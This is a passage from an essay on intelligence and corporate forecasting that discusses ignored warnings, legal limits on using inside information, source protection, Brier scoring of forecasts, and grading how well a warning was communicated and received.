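In the first week of October 1969, the American Watch Committee's report predicted a major North Vietnamese offensive on the Plain of Jars in Laos. The committee repeated the prediction for eight weeks, then dropped it because readers had begun to question a forecast that had not come true. The analysts still believed it. They renewed the warning in mid-January, and the offensive began in mid-February.

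A stated window would have helped. North Vietnamese forces usually attacked there in the dry season, which ended in May. If the report had given a 90% chance of an offensive by the end of May, with the risk spread evenly over the 34 weeks, the estimate should have fallen only to about 87% after eight quiet weeks. The committee could have reported the updated figure each week without seeming to raise a new alarm. When the North Vietnamese built up their forces again in 1971, analysts predicted major attacks but mostly avoided saying that they were imminent.

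Readers also judge a warning by who gives it. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) describes how the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their European colleagues about Russia for months before it annexed Crimea in 2014. Many officials dismissed them as "Russia hawks". In early 2022 France and Germany doubted American warnings about Ukraine, partly because American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq two decades earlier.

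Historical cases of ignored warnings exaggerate how often people are wrong to ignore a warning, because historians rarely write about the times when ignoring one did no harm. An analyst can protect her credibility by telling customers in advance how many false alarms to expect. A customer who knows that seven alarms in eight will be false has less reason to stop listening to her after the third false alarm.

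### Warnings that change what happens

A correct warning can look like a false alarm if the leader acts on it. For example, a chief executive who hears that three directors may vote against him may win one of them back and keep his job. Suppose an analyst gives a 60% chance of dismissal in each of 20 cases, and the leaders use her warnings to prevent half of the dismissals that would otherwise have happened. Six leaders lose their jobs instead of twelve. Anyone who compares her forecasts with the outcomes will conclude that she overstates the risk, because only 30% of the leaders were dismissed.

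Ikani quotes the remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms". This gives an analyst who is often wrong a convenient excuse, so analysts should claim to have prevented an event only if they can say who acted differently because of the warning, and what those people did.

A warning can also bring the event forward, since directors who learn that their date has leaked may hold the vote earlier. In 1973 Israeli leaders were reluctant to mobilise partly because they feared it would encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. A published warning about a company may lead staff to look for other jobs and lenders to ask for their money back, which gives the directors a new reason to act. Market prices on events such as Jensen Huang's exit carry the same risk, because directors can see them too. But a warning may change very little, as when Gorbachev responded to one in June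 1991 by saying that he had the situation under control.

Before issuing a warning, the analyst can write down two probabilities, one if the warning stays with her customer and another if the chief executive learns of it. Later she can score only the one that applied. Warnings to most private customers are less likely to affect the outcome, since directors are unlikely to change their votes because a customer has quietly copied its data.

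### Limits on watching a company

Someone who asks questions about a board may hear things she is not free to use. Countries with large stock markets generally forbid people to trade on important information that a company has not published, and often forbid them to pass it on. A decision to dismiss the chief executive would usually count as such information. Under American law, liability depends mostly on whether someone broke a duty by using or sharing the information. European Union law covers almost anyone who has the information and knows, or should know, that it is inside information.

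An analyst is usually allowed to combine public facts into a conclusion that nobody has published. But if a director tells her the date of a vote at a listed company, she should keep it out of her reports and consult a lawyer. Outsiders predict timing less well than intent partly because they are often not allowed to use the evidence that would give them the date.

A warning can also damage a person's reputation. If the analyst writes that the chief executive lied to the board and this is false, he may sue her. In England, a publisher who relies on the defence of truth has to prove that the statement is true. In the United States, a well-known person generally has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Calling the whole report an estimate does not protect a false statement of fact inside it. The analyst can usually leave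 the accusation out, since the customer needs to know how likely a departure is, not whether the chief executive is honest.

Employees who talk to her may lose their jobs or shares, or face a claim that they broke a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report wrongdoing, often only if they go to particular authorities. These laws are unlikely to cover a conversation about which directors dislike the chief executive.

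Leaving out a source's name may not be enough to protect her. On the evening of 16 November 2023, the four OpenAI directors told Mira Murati of their decision, and few other people can have known. If an analyst had reported the decision that night, readers could have narrowed the source down to a handful of people. Before using a detail, the analyst should count how many people could have known it, and leave it out if there are only a few. She should also not press anyone to break a promise of confidentiality.

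### Scoring the forecasts

The chief executive of the invented company will either stay or go, and neither outcome can show that the analyst's 17% forecast was right or wrong. To judge her forecasts, the analyst needs many of them and a rule for scoring them.

The usual rule is the Brier score. For one forecast it is

(f − o)²,

where f is the probability she gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Her 17% earns 0.03 if he stays and 0.69 if the board forces him out. The average over all her forecasts is lowest, in the long run, if she reports what she really believes.

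Like overall accuracy, a good average score can mean little when events are rare. Suppose three of 100 companies force out their chief executives in a year. A forecaster who gives every company 3% scores 0.0291 without knowing anything about them. The analyst gives ten companies 20% and the other ninety 1%, and two of the three departures are among her ten. She scores 0.0259, which is 11% better. If only one of the three had been among her ten, she would have scored 0.0297, slightly worse than the first forecaster. Because one departure can reverse the comparison, she needs several years of results before it means much.

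She should also record the lead time and compare it with the time each precaution takes. Three days before Huang left, Polymarket's price for his exit was 16%, which left enough time to copy some data but not to find a supplier. Lead time is of little use without a count of false alarms, because an analyst who warns about every company every month will always have warned early.

Judging a warning afterwards depends on a record that the forecaster makes before the event. It should contain every forecast, including the dull ones, with the date, the probability, the window, the reasons and the test that will settle the question. If she changes her mind, she should add a new entry and keep the old one. A colleague should hold a copy, and someone else should judge the outcomes. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* argues that experts who only review their own past work often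 learn the wrong lessons from it.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, say that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts and so do not know how good those forecasts are. But the research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran a tournament in which five university groups competed to predict world events. The organisers used the Brier score, according to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015).

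The best evidence from analysts' everyday work comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In 94% of cases, the analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes divide into three parts:

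Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error
0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016.

Variance depends only on how often the events happened. Discrimination, which measures how well the analysts separated events that happened from those that did not, was 76% of the variance. The best experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock managed about 20%, although they answered different questions. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies. Most of the Canadian analysts' calibration error came from excessive caution, since events they called likely happened more often than they said.

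The researchers also found that about one forecast in five was too vague to score, even though it came with a number. When they assumed middling outcomes for those forecasts, the average score worsened only to 0.090. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), again found that forecasts were very accurate but too cautious, though it could use only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts.

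These results show that careful analysts can forecast political events well, but the results may not apply to changes of control. A variance of 0.240 means that the events happened in about 40% or 60% of cases, whereas forced departures happen in about 3% of company-years. The Canadian scale also had no step between 0 and 10%, where most forecasts about chief executives belong. Mandel and Barnes showed that moving the analysts' probabilities towards the extremes would have improved their calibration, but warned other organisations not to copy this without first studying their own results. Their adjustment turns 10% into zero, which would erase most warnings of a dismissal.

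### Grading the whole warning

A warning also has to reach and convince someone who can act, so Ikani grades it separately on its analysis, its communication and its reception. Each part gets one of five grades, from full success through near success, moderate success or failure, and significant failure to complete failure. Ikani's three cases received these grades:

| Case | Analysis | Communication | Reception |
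|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| The European Union before the annexation of Crimea | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

In the American case, intelligence agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers had entered the Democratic Party's network. An FBI agent telephoned the party to warn it, and the operator put him through to the help desk. The party did not fully cooperate until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails the next month. Better analysis would not have solved this problem, because the party needed someone whose job was to receive such warnings.

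The grades are one scholar's judgements, made from public records after the outcome was known. In all three cases the event happened, so they offer little guidance on how to grade a warning when nothing follows. In that case, a colleague can reread the analyst's dated record and ask whether the evidence in it justified the probability.

In the invented company, her April warning reached the right person in time, so it would earn a high grade for communication. Its analysis deserves a moderate grade at most, whether or not the chief executive keeps the job, because the word "probably" overstated her evidence.
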